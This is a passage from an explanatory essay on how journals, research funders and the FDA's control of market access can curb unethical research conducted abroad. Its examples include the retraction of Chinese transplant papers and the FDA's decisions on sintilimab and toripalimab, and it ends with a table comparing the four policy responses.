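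Organ transplants are the best test of whether journals can enforce ethical rules by rejecting papers, because international medical bodies had already told them to reject research that used organs from executed prisoners. In 2019 Wendy Rogers and colleagues examined 445 papers on transplants in China and found that more than 90% didn't say whether the organs came from executed prisoners. Nearly all failed to report that the donors had consented. Journals later retracted some of the papers, years after the operations. *Nature* also learned of Mei's death only after it had published the Shanghai team's animal research. Editors rely on what scientists send them, and a scientist who has forged an approval or hidden a death won't mention it. Rejecting a paper also comes too late to protect the people in the study.

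The United States has a stronger influence over foreign research because companies want access to its drug market. The FDA can approve a drug based on foreign data alone, but the results must apply to American patients and medical practice, and inspectors must be able to check them. The agency also expects foreign studies to have independent ethics review and informed consent.

Sintilimab was a test case for the first of these requirements. The Chinese company Innovent developed the drug, an antibody that helps the immune system attack tumours, and the American company Eli Lilly asked the FDA to approve it for lung cancer. All 397 patients in the main trial were in China. On 10 February 2022, the FDA's cancer advisers voted 14 to 1 that the companies should run more trials before approval to show that the results held for Americans. The FDA turned the drug down the next month.

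The objections to the trial were mostly scientific. It compared sintilimab plus chemotherapy with chemotherapy alone, although American doctors already added a similar antibody to chemotherapy that lengthened patients' lives. It also measured how long the cancer stayed in check rather than how long patients survived. The decision meant forgoing a drug that Lilly had promised to sell for less than its competitors charged. Some also saw the decision as inconsistent, because in 2019 the FDA's head of cancer drugs, Richard Pazdur, had welcomed the prospect of cheaper Chinese antibodies.

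The FDA still accepted some Chinese research. In October 2023 it approved toripalimab, another Chinese antibody, based on trials run entirely in Asia. The drug treats a cancer of the upper throat that is rare in the United States, where patients had few alternatives. Companies could see what the agency wanted, and those that hope for American sales now have good reason to run trials in several countries. The FDA's approach is probably the most effective of the four responses, though it is better at enforcing sound evidence than at protecting participants. It protects them only as far as inspectors can verify how they were treated.

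Each response would have reached some abuses and missed others:

| Response | Indian study that left women without screening | Mei's treatment in Shanghai | Start-up that edits embryos abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting procedural burdens at home | No effect | No effect | No effect, since no American trial is possible |
| Rules attached to funding | Could have prevented it, because American public money paid | Little effect, because her family paid much of the cost | No effect on private investors |
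| Journals refusing the work | Only after the deaths | Only after her death, and only if editors knew | Little, because customers don't need a published paper |
| Market access | No effect, because there was no product to approve | Only if a company later sought approval abroad | None, because parents can travel |

The incentive that market access creates also depends on the strict country keeping its standards. If the FDA accepted weaker evidence to keep pace with China, companies in Shanghai and Boston would have less reason to produce stronger evidence.
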